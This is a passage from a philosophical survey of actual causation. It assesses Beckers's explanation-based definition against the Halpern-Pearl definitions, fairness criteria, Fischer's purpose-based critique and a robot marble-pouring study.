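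The modified definition and the explanation-based definition differ in what "sufficient" means. Under the modified definition, something is sufficient if the outcome occurs in the actual context without any other intervention, so an alternative is insufficient only if the outcome would not have occurred. Under the explanation-based definition, an alternative is insufficient if it no longer guarantees the outcome along the network, even if the outcome would have occurred anyway. The explanation-based definition can therefore identify single causes in cases of overdetermination.

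### Suzy, the trainee and the gunmen

In late preemption, Suzy's throw guarantees her hit (SH), and her hit guarantees that the bottle shatters (BS), whatever Billy's rock does. Her throw is therefore strongly sufficient along a network of SH and BS. If she had not thrown, SH would have been 0, and whether the bottle shattered would have depended on Billy's hit (BH). Because BH is outside the network and could take either value, her not throwing cannot replace her throw, so her throw is a cause.

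Billy's throw is only weakly sufficient for the bottle to shatter. In every context, if he throws and nobody interferes, the bottle shatters, because either Suzy's rock hits it or his does. But his throw does not determine whose rock hits, since the values of SH and BH both depend on Suzy, so no network connects his throw to the shattering. We could add the fact that Suzy threw, but this guarantees the shattering by itself and makes his throw redundant. His throw is therefore not part of any good sufficient explanation, and not a cause. The definition gets this case right because it requires a network. Beckers showed that a definition based on weak sufficiency would have counted his throw as a cause, since his not throwing is not even weakly sufficient.

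In the backup assassin case, the trainee's shot guarantees the victim's death directly. Not shooting would also have led to the death, but only through the supervisor, who is not in the first explanation's network. Not shooting therefore cannot replace shooting, so the trainee's shot is a cause.

If the trainee had lost his nerve and the supervisor had shot the victim, the trainee's holding fire would be a good sufficient explanation of the death, with the supervisor's shot in the network. But it would not be a cause, because shooting would have guaranteed the death without the supervisor and can therefore replace holding fire. The trainee's holding fire plays the same role here as the fire in the sprinkler case. Adding variables also causes the same problem as before. If the model includes the trainee's bullet, each of his choices has a separate route to the death, and whichever one he makes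 counts as a cause.

The case of the two gunmen is simpler. The first shot guarantees the death whatever the second gunman does. If the first gunman had not fired, the death would have depended on the second gunman's shot, which is outside the network. The first shot is therefore a cause by itself, and so is the second.

### Other disagreements with the modified definition

The explanation-based definition also gives a more acceptable answer about the obedient henchman in Rosenberg and Glymour's gang example. It counts his shot as a cause because the shot guaranteed the victim's death by itself, whereas holding his fire would not have guaranteed it. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, his shot is not even part of a cause.

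Beckers's definition and the modified definition also disagree about the loaded gun example, in which a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots it, or if C shoots his own. Beckers examines several versions that differ only in how B's behaviour and C's are related. In all of them, his definition counts A's loading of the gun as a cause if and only if B shoots it. The modified definition gives a different result in the version where C shoots only if B doesn't. Suppose that A loads the gun, B does not shoot and C does. The prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded the gun and B had tried to shoot it, but neither change alone would have saved him. The modified definition therefore counts A's loading as part of a cause of the death, even though nobody fired that gun.

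Beckers seems to be mistaken in claiming a further advantage for his definition in an example where five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two voters agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first disagrees, the first voter's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so everyone goes. The modified definition counts every vote as at least part of a cause, whereas Beckers writes that his own definition selects only the first two.

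However, the first vote to go and the three votes to stay together guarantee that everyone goes, and no three of these votes do so alone. If the second voter also votes to go, the first two agree and everyone goes. If the second votes to stay, the last four agree and the first disagrees, so everyone still goes. Changing one of the three votes from stay to go would remove the guarantee, because the second voter could then vote to stay and give that side a majority. So each vote to stay is an actual cause of going on the round-up. Halpern responded to the example by adding variables to the model, and Beckers would need some such remedy too.

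The definition also does not help with Halpern and Hitchcock's example of the unneeded antidote. It counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, just as it counts each gunman's shot as a cause of the death.

### The railway switch

The definition also counts the engineer's flip of the switch as a cause of the train's arrival if the model has a variable for each track. The flip guarantees the arrival through a network that includes the right-hand track but not the left-hand one. If the engineer had left the switch alone, the train would have arrived by the left-hand track, so leaving the switch alone cannot replace flipping it within that network.

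In 2021, Beckers instead used a single variable for the track, with the values left, right and neither. "Neither" covers the possibility that the train breaks down. Either position of the switch then guarantees the train's arrival along the same network. Each position can replace the other, so flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival.

The third model of the story has variables for whether each track is blocked. In this model, the flip and the clear right-hand track together guarantee that the train arrives. Without the flip, the clear right-hand track would not guarantee the arrival, so the flip is a cause. The clear left-hand track is also a cause, although the train never used it, because there is a second good explanation: both tracks are clear, so the train arrives whichever way the switch is set.

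Lee and Bareinboim object to definitions that count switches as causes. In their example, a switch sends current through one of two circuits, and either circuit turns on the same light. They argue that the switch only changes the route to an inevitable outcome. They warn that a system for explaining decisions could make the same mistake by crediting an outcome to a feature that only changed how it came about. Their explicit targets include Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition and his 2025 definition. Beckers describes the 2025 definition's verdicts as almost identical to those of the definition discussed here, and the objection applies to this definition too.

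Lee and Bareinboim disagree with Beckers about what an alternative must do to show that something was not a cause. For Lee and Bareinboim, roughly, both values need only produce the outcome in the same way, even if by different routes. For Beckers, the alternative must work through the same network or part of it. Most people's judgment about the train supports Lee and Bareinboim, but another story with the same equations supports Beckers.

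### Two biased recruiters

Beckers describes a firm that hires a candidate only if neither Billy nor Cindy rejects them. Billy rejects religious candidates, and Cindy rejects the rest. Let R stand for the candidate being religious, BR and CR for rejection by Billy and by Cindy, and J for the candidate getting the job. The equations are BR = R, CR = not R, and J = not BR and not CR. No candidate gets the job, so the outcome never depends on religion by the but-for test.

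Billy rejects a religious job candidate. Her religion guarantees the rejection, which in turn guarantees that she doesn't get the job, whatever Cindy, the second recruiter, does. If she had not been religious, Billy would not have rejected her, and the outcome would have depended on Cindy, who is outside the network. Her religion is therefore an actual cause of her not getting the job. This seems right, and it would be odd for the firm to answer a complaint by saying that Cindy would have discriminated against her if she had not been religious.

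These equations are the same as those for the railway switch, with religion in place of the switch, the two recruiters in place of the tracks, and not getting the job in place of arriving. Lee and Bareinboim's definition therefore implies that the candidate's religion did not cause the firm to turn her down.

Lee and Bareinboim's two remedies for early preemption are of limited use here. The first is to make the outcome more specific. The candidate's religion did cause her to be rejected *by Billy*, but she may want to know why she didn't get the job. The second is to treat Cindy's voluntary decision as independent of what prompted it. We can then hold her decision fixed, and religion becomes a cause. But Billy's decision was just as voluntary, and treating it the same way would cut the link between the candidate's religion and his decision to reject her, so religion would again not be a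 cause.

The example gives Beckers only limited support, however. He cites the intuition that the outcome is *unfair*, but people may judge it unfair because Billy discriminated, whether or not they think religion caused the outcome. In a harmless story with the same equations, a firm interviews religious candidates on Monday and everyone else on Saturday, and both interviewers hire everyone they meet. By the same reasoning, a religious candidate's faith caused her to get the job. Few people would say so, since it only determined the day of her interview. As with the antidote, the equations do not capture everything that affects people's judgments. The recruiter example shows that counting a switch as a cause can be reasonable, but not that it always is.

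### From causes to fairness

Beckers also uses his account of causation to define fairness. Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced a common standard, *counterfactual fairness*, in 2017. In its basic form, it requires that a protected feature, such as religion, never be a but-for cause of an outcome. The firm with the two biased recruiters meets this standard because it turns everyone down.

Later researchers applied the requirement only to dependence along *unfair paths*, since some influences, such as gender's effect on a loan decision through salary, may be legitimate. This restriction doesn't help with the recruiters by itself, because the firm still passes if both paths are unfair, as the standard is then the same as the original.

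Beckers defines fairness in terms of actual causation instead of dependence. Given a protected variable and a set of unfair paths, he calls a causal model *fair* if the protected variable is not an actual cause of the outcome in any context along a network of only unfair paths. The hiring model fails this test in both contexts, because religion is a cause along Billy's path when the candidate is religious, and lack of religion is a cause along Cindy's path when the candidate is not.

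The definition can also separate fair and unfair paths when an outcome depends on both. Suppose a bank refuses loans only to applicants who have both a low salary and a low reliability rating, and that in its model being a woman leads to both. Only the path through salary is fair. We can include a woman's low salary among the conditions instead of in the network, so that her gender and salary guarantee refusal along the path through the rating alone. A man with the same salary would get a better rating and the loan, so her gender is a cause of the refusal along an unfair path, and the model is unfair.

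This test applies to a whole decision process, and a single context is enough to make the process unfair. It is deterministic, though Beckers expects that a probabilistic version would be easy to develop. The test does not determine which paths are unfair, so that has to be decided separately. In the interview example, religion is a cause of being hired along the path through the Monday interview, so whether the firm is unfair depends on whether that path is classified as unfair. A firm that schedules interviews around religious observance can reasonably deny that it is. For fairness, counting a switch as a cause therefore does little harm as long as people can agree on which paths are legitimate.

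The table below compares the explanation-based definition with the but-for test and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, using the simplest models described above. "Part of a cause" means that the event is a cause only together with another event.

| Candidate cause and outcome | But-for test | Modified Halpern-Pearl | Explanation-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw, shattering | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
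| Billy's throw, shattering | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Trainee's shot, death | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Trainee's holding fire, death by the supervisor's shot | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Each gunman's shot, death | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| Gang leader's shot, death | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Henchman's shot, death | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
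| Fire, building's survival | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Sprinklers, building's survival | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Rich applicant's income (rather than 200,000), approval | Not a cause | Not a cause for this alternative | Cause |
| Rich applicant's deposit, approval | Not a cause | Part of a cause | Not a cause |
| Flipping the switch, arrival (a variable for each track) | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
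| Flipping the switch, arrival (one variable for the track) | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Candidate's religion, not getting the job | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |

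## Does knowing the actual cause help someone who wants to change the outcome?

Under Beckers's definition, as in most people's judgment, Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not. Suppose the bottle's owner wanted to save it. Stopping only one child would not have worked, because the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. She needed to stop both children, and the same would have been true if Billy's rock had arrived first, so it is hard to see how knowing whose rock broke the bottle would have helped her.

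Fischer bases what he calls the challenge of purpose on this case. If we judge a concept by how well it serves our goals, we have to specify the goal, because a change that suits one goal may not suit another. People use the concept of actual causation both to choose what to intervene on and to decide who is responsible. Fischer argues that these uses conflict in late preemption, because we have no reason to exclude Billy's throw from the causes if the concept is meant to guide intervention, but may have a good reason if it is meant to assign responsibility.

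### The bottle's owner

Fischer examines the updated Halpern-Pearl definition with Halpern and Hitchcock's normality test added, and asks how each condition helps someone who wants to intervene. Most of them help. One requires that the cause actually occurred, which is useful to a doctor treating back pain, who needs to know which of the many possible causes this patient has. Fischer grants that this reason is weaker for harms that can't be undone, such as a broken bottle. Another condition requires that no smaller part of the cause would be enough, which saves the agent unnecessary effort. Allowing contingencies also helps, because it shows that stopping Suzy can save the bottle when combined with another intervention.

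The normality test directs attention to abnormal factors, which are often the better targets for intervention, as Hitchcock and Knobe argued. One exception is a case where a meteor hits Suzy's house and kills her. The meteor is much more abnormal than her being at home, but the best way to save her would have been to get her out of the house.

Clause (b) is the part of the definition that excludes Billy's throw. It requires the outcome to persist when the cause is in place and parts of the process return to their actual values. Fischer considers several attempts to show how this clause could be useful to the bottle's owner, but he can find no such use.

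Hitchcock and Knobe treat causes as events that make a difference in a more normal version of the situation. In the normal version of this story, neither child throws and the bottle stays intact. Adding either Suzy's throw or Billy's would break it, so Hitchcock and Knobe's account gives no reason to distinguish the two throws.

Hitchcock later proposed that claims of actual causation identify effects along particular routes, which helps people combine interventions. Fischer agrees that this makes it useful to know about Suzy's throw. However, the owner would need the same combination of interventions if Billy had thrown first and Suzy's rock had arrived too late.

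People may also focus on Suzy because everyone can see her rock hit the bottle, whereas judging Billy's role means working out whether his rock was fast enough and on target. That wouldn't explain why they should focus on her. The story stipulates that Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so he was a real threat to it.

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which has no clause (b), suggests a different defence. Its witness for Suzy's throw holds Billy's hit (BH) at its actual value of 0. Making the shattering depend on Billy's throw would require changing something about Suzy's throw or her rock. If leaving things as they are takes less effort than changing them, Suzy might be the easier target for intervention.

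Fischer responds that holding BH at its actual value of 0 takes no less effort than changing it from 1 to 0. Billy's rock missed only because Suzy's had already destroyed the bottle. If somebody stops Suzy, the bottle is still standing in the path of Billy's rock, and the only way to keep BH at 0 is to block the rock or move the bottle, which are also the ways to change BH from 1 to 0. The precise timing of the rocks doesn't make Suzy a better target either, since the owner must deal with both throwers.

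Fischer does not conclude that clause (b) should be dropped. One example can't settle that, and a version of the loader case shows that some restriction is necessary. In it, A doesn't load B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner with his own gun. Somebody who wants to save the prisoner should stop C and can ignore A. But without clause (b), A's failure to load the gun counts as a cause of the death. The witness can include C's not shooting, so the prisoner lives, and nothing requires A's behaviour to have made any difference. By the same reasoning, an irrelevant fact such as the colour of a guard's hat would also count as a cause.

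Fischer suggests that even for intervention we may need more than one causal concept. A simpler answer would be to list the smallest sets of interventions that would have prevented the outcome. The bottle would have survived if someone had protected it, or had stopped both Suzy (or her rock) and Billy (or his). Stopping C would have been enough to save the prisoner. Making this list only requires applying the but-for test to combinations of events, so anyone with the causal model can do it without deciding what the actual cause was.

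### Holding someone responsible

Fischer gets partly different answers when applying the same conditions to responsibility. What actually occurred matters, because a court needs to know how a particular harm came about. The court should also leave out irrelevant details when it specifies what someone is responsible for. The but-for test alone would be a poor guide, because Suzy can't excuse herself by pointing out that Billy would have broken the bottle anyway. Legal theorists disagree about normality. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré made it part of the legal concept of causation, whereas Richard Wright thinks it matters only later, when a court assesses responsibility.

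Suppose one client sends Suzy to kill someone, and another client independently sends Billy to kill the same person. Suzy fires slightly before Billy, and her bullet kills the victim at once. Whether to exclude Billy depends on what holding people responsible is supposed to achieve.

The philosopher Moritz Schlick held that punishment should reform the wrongdoer and deter others. Someone with these aims has as much reason to discourage Billy's attempt as Suzy's, since either could have killed the victim. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, by contrast, is a retributivist, who thinks wrongdoers deserve punishment in proportion to the wrong they actually do. On his view, Suzy deserves a more severe punishment because she caused the death. Billy can appropriately feel relief that he narrowly avoided causing it, even though he tried to kill the victim and the victim died.

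Deterrence is a kind of intervention, and it gives no more reason to single out Suzy than the owner's wish to save her bottle does. Only a backward-looking view of responsibility requires the distinction, so the conflict is not simply between intervention and responsibility. Fischer does not try to decide between these views, and he notes that philosophers have offered other explanations for the feelings Moore describes. Appealing to those feelings also risks circularity. If Billy feels relieved *because* he believes that he didn't cause the death, his relief is not independent evidence that the causal distinction matters.

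### What Beckers's definition offers the owner

Beckers claims less for actual causes than for counterfactual explanations. An actual cause identifies alternatives that would not have *guaranteed* the outcome under the same conditions, but the outcome might still have occurred with those alternatives.

Beckers's rich applicant shows why this can be worth knowing. Suppose that before applying she considers spending all her savings and moving to a job that pays 200,000. Since her income being 250,000 rather than 200,000 is a cause of the approval, she knows that the new income might not be enough. To be approved with it, she would have to keep just over 5,000 of her savings. The weaker promise suits her because she wants to preserve the outcome, whereas the bottle's owner wants a different outcome.

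Fischer does not apply the challenge of purpose to this definition, so the argument in the rest of this subsection is neither his nor Beckers's. The definition counts Suzy's throw as a cause along a network that contains her hit. The owner can infer that if Suzy throws and nobody interferes with her rock, the bottle will break whatever happens to Billy's rock. This is useful because she then knows that stopping Billy alone would be a waste of effort. She can also infer that without Suzy's throw, the breakage would no longer be guaranteed, so catching Billy's rock might save the bottle. But she can't infer that she has to catch it, even though the bottle still breaks if she stops only Suzy.

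Naming the network gives the owner another place to intervene, since she could swat Suzy's rock out of the air, but it doesn't fill this gap because it leaves out Billy. A good explanation has to leave him out, since his throw is redundant once Suzy has thrown. In this case, the ban on redundant conditions removes the information the owner most needs.

Counterfactual explanations are more helpful than knowing the actual cause to someone who wants to change the outcome. One explanation compares Suzy throwing with Suzy not throwing, while holding fixed that Billy's rock misses. This amounts to advice to stop Suzy and catch Billy's rock. Another compares both children throwing with neither throwing, which amounts to advice to stop both. The second piece of advice is probably easier to follow.

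Beckers could reply that counterfactual explanations are for people who want a different outcome, and that he introduced actual causes for cases where no short counterfactual explanation exists. Using the two for different purposes is reasonable, but it doesn't give the owner a reason to care which throw was the actual cause.

The definition also draws a distinction that is of little use to someone who wants the bottle to break, such as a film director who needs it broken for a scene. Suzy's throw guarantees that the bottle breaks as long as nobody interferes with her rock. Billy's throw guarantees it as long as nobody interferes with his, because his rock will hit the bottle if Suzy's doesn't. The director can therefore rely on either child, yet the definition counts only Suzy's throw as a cause, because no network connects Billy's throw to the shattering. This is a reasonable description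 of how the bottle broke, but neither the owner nor the director needs it to decide what to do.

The definition is more helpful in symmetric overdetermination than in preemption, where the list of causes omits the backup. In symmetric overdetermination, it counts each gunman's shot as a cause, so a bodyguard with a complete list of the causes would know whom to stop.

### Total, path-changing and contributing causes

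One way out is to give up the search for a single concept. Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, argues that three existing tests each define a legitimate kind of actual cause:

- A *total* cause passes the but-for test.
- A *path-changing* cause is one on which the outcome depends when certain other variables keep their actual values, as in the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.
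- A *contributing* cause is one on which the outcome depends when other variables may also take values they did not actually have, subject to clause (b), as in the updated definition.

Every total cause is also path-changing, and every path-changing cause is also contributing. The narrowest label that applies indicates roughly how much an agent must do to prevent the outcome. Stopping a total cause is enough. If a cause is path-changing but not total, the agent must also deal with a threat that stopping it creates or makes more acute. If it is only contributing, the agent must also intervene on other causes that are already active.

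Path-changing causes are particularly easy to misjudge, because the backup may become visible only after someone removes the first cause. Suppose a fuse blows whenever you switch on the toaster, so you blame the fuse for your lack of toast. If you bypass it, you may discover that it was preventing a short circuit from starting a fire. Similarly, if a trainee assassin only ever wounds his victims but his backup, the supervisor, always kills, stopping only the trainee makes matters worse.

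Fischer illustrates contributing causes with a board of eleven members, eight of whom oppose a policy. Each opponent's vote contributes to its defeat, but a supporter must persuade at least three of them to change the result. The supporter can't learn that number from the label "contributing", but can work it out from Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which is 1/3 for each opponent because three votes must change.

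| Event and outcome | Narrowest label | What preventing the outcome requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lone assassin's shot, death | Total | Stopping the assassin |
| Gang leader's shot, death | Total | Stopping the leader, since the henchman copies him |
| Henchman's shot, death | Contributing | Stopping the leader |
| Trainee's shot, death | Path-changing | Stopping the trainee and then the supervisor |
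| Each gunman's shot, death | Contributing | Stopping both gunmen |
| Suzy's throw, shattering | Path-changing | Stopping both children |
| Billy's throw, shattering | None | Stopping both children |

The distinction fits the gang example well. Both men caused the death, but only the leader had full control over whether it happened. The modified definition captures his control but does not count the henchman's shot as a cause. Beckers's definition counts both shots as causes but does not show that stopping the leader would have been enough, so adding Fischer's labels would improve it.

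The labels are less helpful in late preemption. If Suzy's throw is labelled path-changing, the owner can tell that stopping her won't be enough. But Billy's throw gets no label, since even the updated definition excludes it, so the owner still has to find out who the backup is. Billy's rock is also already in the air, so stopping Suzy doesn't create the threat from him in the way that stopping the trainee creates the threat from the supervisor. Fischer says that other situations may require further concepts, and late preemption seems to be one of them. He also suggests that people who want to *preserve* an outcome may need a concept of causes that guarantee it regardless of other factors, which is close to what the rich applicant gets from Beckers's definition.

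### A robot that spills marbles

In *Robot Pouring*, Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025) tested whether actual causes can help a robot correct its mistakes. In a physics simulation, a robot arm poured marbles from one container into another. They varied how full the first container was, and the capacity and width of the second relative to the first. Even one spilled marble counted as a spill.

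To build a causal model for analysing these spills, they simulated 6,000 trials and used an algorithm to infer from the data which variables influence which. Fullness and relative width affected spilling directly. Fullness also affected it indirectly, through how the volume of marbles compared with the space available, and relative capacity affected it only in this way. They then used neural networks to estimate the probabilities.

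To identify causes, the study used Luke Fenton-Glynn's probabilistic extension of the Halpern-Pearl approach. In the version that Maldonado and colleagues adopt, X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause of Y if

P(Y | do(W = w\*, X = x, Z′ = z\*)) > P(Y | do(W = w\*, X = x′))

Here "do" marks an intervention, W contains the variables off the route from X to Y, and w\* and z\* are actual values. The inequality must hold for every set Z′ of variables between X and Y on the route, including the empty set. Roughly, given the other circumstances, the actual value of X must have made the outcome more probable than the alternative value would have.

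After a spill, the procedure finds a new setting for one variable in three steps:

1. It finds the alternative values that satisfy the inequality.
2. It keeps those for which the predicted probability of a spill is below a chosen threshold.
3. It selects the one closest to the current value.

The right correction varied from spill to spill. In one example, the first container was about half full and the second was only 70% as wide. Widening the second to 89% of the first's width reduced the predicted probability of a spill to about 20%, while changing the amount poured would hardly have helped. In another, the first container was 91% full and the second was slightly wider but held much less. Filling the first container only 53% full would have helped, but changing the second's width would not.

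The main test used 3,000 new trials, of which 1,216 resulted in spills, and a threshold of 10%.

| Variable changed | Spills for which the procedure found a new value | Success rate with the new value |
|---|---|---|
| Relative width | 97.9% (1,191) | 88.7% |
| Fullness | 59% (718) | 86.9% |
| Relative capacity | 2.7% | Not tested |

Of all the spills, including those for which the procedure found no new value, changing the width corrected about 87% and changing the fullness corrected about 51%. These are good results, but they do not test Beckers's definition. Maldonado and colleagues cite his paper for the idea that actual causes can guide action, but their inequality requires neither strong sufficiency nor a network that others must leave alone. The procedure also changes only one variable at a time, so it could not help an owner who has to stop both Suzy and Billy.

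The concept of an actual cause may also have contributed little to the results. Whenever the left-hand side of the inequality is at least 10%, every alternative with a predicted probability below 10% satisfies it. In such trials, the robot would choose the same value if it skipped the first step and just looked for the nearest setting unlikely to cause a spill. The study does show that considering the circumstances of a particular spill helps. For example, the capacity of the second container hardly affected the estimated probability of a spill when that probability was averaged over all levels of fullness. But a robot can consider those circumstances by predicting the effects of interventions, without deciding what caused the spill.

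### The cost of assuming a fully known model

Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model. If the bottle's owner had such a model and knew the context, she would not need to know whose throw was the cause. The assumption is less of a problem when one person has the model and explains the outcome to someone who doesn't. But an owner who hears only that Suzy broke the bottle may stop only Suzy next time, and Billy's throw would then break another bottle.

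Knowing that an outcome would no longer be guaranteed is also much less useful under determinism. If Billy never misses, an owner who stops only Suzy gains nothing. If he sometimes misses, the owner gains something, but how much depends on how often each child hits, not on whose rock arrived first. Suppose Suzy hits half the time and Billy nine times out of ten, independently of each other. Together they break a bottle with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Stopping Suzy reduces this to 0.9, while stopping Billy reduces it to 0.5. An owner who can stop only one should choose Billy, even if Suzy broke the last bottle. Fischer mentions a case of this kind, in which stopping the child judged to be the actual cause is the less effective choice.

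Beckers expects that his definitions can be extended to probabilistic models, but an agent would still have to obtain such a model, which can take a lot of work. In the pouring study, the researchers relied on thousands of simulated trials for a task with only five variables, and they stress that their analysis is only as reliable as the causal graph and the estimated probabilities. A robot in a real kitchen would also have to measure its containers accurately, and it might have only two widths to choose from.

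## Does the proposal do without counterfactual dependence?

Beckers presented the 2022 definition as the first that rests entirely on action-guiding explanations. It starts from what guarantees an outcome, where the but-for test starts from what the outcome depends on, so it may seem to leave counterfactual dependence behind. That could mean any of three things:

- Some events are actual causes even though the outcome did not depend on them.
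- The definition contains no counterfactuals.
- Explanation is more basic than dependence, so an account of causation should begin with explanation.

One of these claims can be true without the other. For example, many causes under the Halpern-Pearl definitions fail the but-for test, but the definitions consist almost entirely of counterfactuals.

### Causes without dependence

Beckers's definition accepts causes on which the outcome did not depend. Under it, each gunman's shot caused the victim's death, and the rich applicant's income caused the approval of a loan she would have got with no income. The definition also counts any single event that passes the but-for test as a cause. In 2021, Beckers treated this as a requirement. He noted wide agreement that dependence is enough for causation, and rejected one of his candidate definitions for breaking the rule.

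The definition also departs further from dependence than the Halpern-Pearl definitions do. Those require that the outcome depend on the cause under at least one intervention on other variables, and Beckers calls such definitions "strongly counterfactual". His own is not, as he shows with an abstract example that fits the following story. Ann posts a parcel (A = 1) and ticks a box asking for it to go by rail (X = 1). If she had left the box blank, a clerk would have chosen between road (W = 1) and air (W = 0). N stands for the route and Y for the parcel's arrival:

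- N = 0 (not sent) if A = 0
- N = 1 (rail) if A = 1 and X = 1
- N = 2 (road) if A = 1, X = 0 and W = 1
- N = 3 (air) if A = 1, X = 0 and W = 0
- Y = 0 if N = 0, and Y = 1 otherwise

No intervention makes the parcel's arrival depend on the ticked box. A posted parcel arrives by some route whether or not Ann ticks the box, an unposted one never arrives, and if we fix the route, the box no longer matters. The definition still counts the tick as a cause, because the network includes the route, and posting the parcel and ticking the box together guarantee that it goes by rail and arrives. If Ann leaves the box blank, the route depends on the clerk, who is outside the network, so a blank box cannot replace a ticked one in this guarantee.

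Beckers finds both answers plausible for the abstract example. In the parcel story, the tick only selected the route, so his definition seems to give the wrong answer. It gives that answer because it requires the conditions to fix the exact value of every variable in the network. The same requirement prevented the rich applicant's deposit from counting as a cause.

### Does the definition contain counterfactuals?

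Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung has questions about what we observe, such as whether people with deposit boxes get loans. The middle rung has questions about interventions, such as whether renting a box would secure a loan. The top rung has counterfactuals in the strict sense, which are questions about a case that has already turned out one way, such as whether a refused applicant would have been approved with a higher income.

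One could argue that Beckers's definition never needs counterfactuals, the top rung of the causal hierarchy. Whether an income of 250,000 guarantees a loan, and whether 200,000 does, are questions about interventions, and each has the same answer for every applicant. The only facts we need about a particular applicant are her actual income and savings, which we can observe. By contrast, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition requires us to know what would have happened to this applicant, in her own context, if her income had been different.

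The argument is correct, but it shows less than it seems to. Beckers proved that the 2021 version of the definition gives the same verdicts whether the conditions must guarantee the outcome in every context or only in the actual one. Strong sufficiency already lets all variables outside the network take any value, except those in the conditions themselves. The context affects the outcome only through these free variables, so letting them vary already covers any change of context. We can therefore read the same condition either as a general claim about interventions or as a claim about what would have happened in this case.

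The definition also compares the cause with an alternative, which must not be able to guarantee the outcome in its place. The outcome itself need not depend on the cause, but whether it is guaranteed must. The first gunman's shot guaranteed the victim's death whatever the second gunman did. If the first gunman had held his fire, the victim would still have died, but there would have been no such guarantee. Beckers described this kind of comparison as "explicitly counterfactual in nature" and placed his definition within the counterfactual approach.

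In 2021 Beckers also tried a version without the comparison, which he considered more neutral. He deleted the cause from the conditions and checked whether the rest were still sufficient, without supposing that anything else happened instead. But if the cause was sufficient by itself, deleting it leaves no conditions, and an empty set of conditions is never strongly sufficient for anything. Every event that is strongly sufficient by itself would therefore be a cause. Flipping the railway switch would cause the train's arrival even in the model with a single variable for the track, and the fire in the office building would cause the building's survival. Beckers used the fire example to show that actual causes guide action better than mere parts of explanations do, so he cannot drop the comparison without losing that argument.

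### Is explanation more basic than dependence?

To find out whether an explanation is good, we have to use the equations of a causal model, which already determine what depends on what. For example, BS = SH or BH determines whether the bottle would shatter under any combination of hits. In 2025, Beckers proved that a model has an arrow from X to Y if and only if Y depends on X in some situation where an intervention fixes all the other variables. Anyone who has the model therefore has the facts about dependence before defining what an explanation is. Woodward's what-if questions, on which Beckers models his explanations, are also about dependence.

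A defender could try to read the equations as regularities instead of counterfactuals. Ackermans points out that the formal conditions of Andreas and Günther's definition do not settle what the equations mean, so two people can read them in these different ways and still agree about every cause. The same seems true of Beckers's definition. But if the equations are read as regularities, the basic notion would be regularity rather than explanation.

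Explanation could still come first in a weaker sense. A causal model contains many patterns of sufficiency and dependence, and each definition of actual causation selects one of them. We might use an account of what explanations are for to decide which pattern to select. If so, Beckers has offered a reason to prefer one definition to others, but he has not replaced dependence with explanation, because all of these definitions presuppose facts about dependence.

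### What did explanation add to the 2021 definition?

We can check how good that reason is, because Beckers reached almost the same definition in 2021 without mentioning explanation or action. He built his twelve definitions that year from the idea behind the NESS test. One was impossible to satisfy, because it required the outcome both to occur and not to occur in the actual situation. Several others were equivalent, which left six.

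One of the six was the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Beckers eliminated four more. He rejected one because it counted only variables in the outcome's own equation as causes, and another because it excluded some but-for causes. He thought the other two gave the wrong verdict, one on Billy's throw and the other on the railway switch.

Beckers then compared the remaining definition with the three Halpern-Pearl definitions. To stay neutral, he used mostly Halpern and Pearl's own examples and judgments. He had warned in the same paper that examples alone could not produce a consensus, but he relied heavily on them to select his definition.

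The 2022 version excludes redundancy slightly differently. In 2021 the cause itself could contain no unnecessary part, whereas in 2022 the whole explanation must contain no unnecessary conditions or network variables.

The appeal to explanation contributes most to the rule about networks. Under both versions, something is not a cause if an alternative would have guaranteed the outcome through the same network or part of it. In 2021, Beckers justified this by treating the network as a means to an end. If the alternative reaches the same end with fewer means, the actual value was not necessary. The 2022 paper explains that fewer means are better because an agent must protect every variable in the network, such as the sprinklers in the office building, from interference. This reason does not depend on anyone's judgment about what caused what.

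Action-guidance supports the general form of the definition better than its details. The definition requires the network's variables to take exact values, but an agent who wants to keep a loan doesn't need this, since any savings above a certain level would do. Beckers also had the definition before he had this justification for it, so the fact that action-guidance leads to a definition with mostly acceptable verdicts is weaker evidence than if he had started from action-guidance and found the verdicts afterwards.

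### Equations that leave several values open

In 2025, Beckers reached nearly the same verdicts by yet another route, starting from the role causal claims play when people learn or communicate a causal model. If Y depends on X in some situation, then X must be upstream of Y in the model, so a single true statement of dependence gives a listener some information about the model's structure. But Y need not depend on every variable upstream of it. Suppose Z determines whether a number X is positive or negative, and Y is the absolute value of X. Then Z is upstream of Y, but Y never depends on Z.

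Beckers carries out this idea with *nondeterministic causal models*, whose equations can allow more than one value. The equation Y ∈ {0, 1}, for example, leaves open whether Y is 0 or 1, and doesn't assign probabilities to the two values. To evaluate a counterfactual in such a model, one follows two rules:

1. If the variables in Y's equation keep the values they actually had, Y keeps its actual value too.
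2. If any of them changes, Y may take any value that its equation allows.

Suppose a patient can receive one of two treatments, each of which sometimes works. She gets the usual treatment and does not recover. If the equation for recovery includes the treatment, she *might* have recovered with the other one, since the equation allows either result. If we leave the treatment out of the equation, then by the first rule she would still not have recovered with the other one.

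Experiments can't distinguish these two models, because in both, patients sometimes recover and sometimes don't, whichever treatment a doctor gives them. The models differ only in the counterfactual about this patient. In a deterministic model whose context we know, the distinction disappears, because the results of interventions settle all the counterfactuals.

Beckers then imagines an ideal researcher who has run every possible experiment in every context at least once. If the world were deterministic, one run of each would be enough, and two different results from the same experiment in the same context would prove that somebody had made a mistake. Without determinism, another run might always show a new possibility. The researcher therefore has to rely on simplicity, which can mean either that a model allows few results or that few of its variables lie upstream of others. Removing an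 arrow makes a model simpler in the second sense, but the model then has to allow more results.

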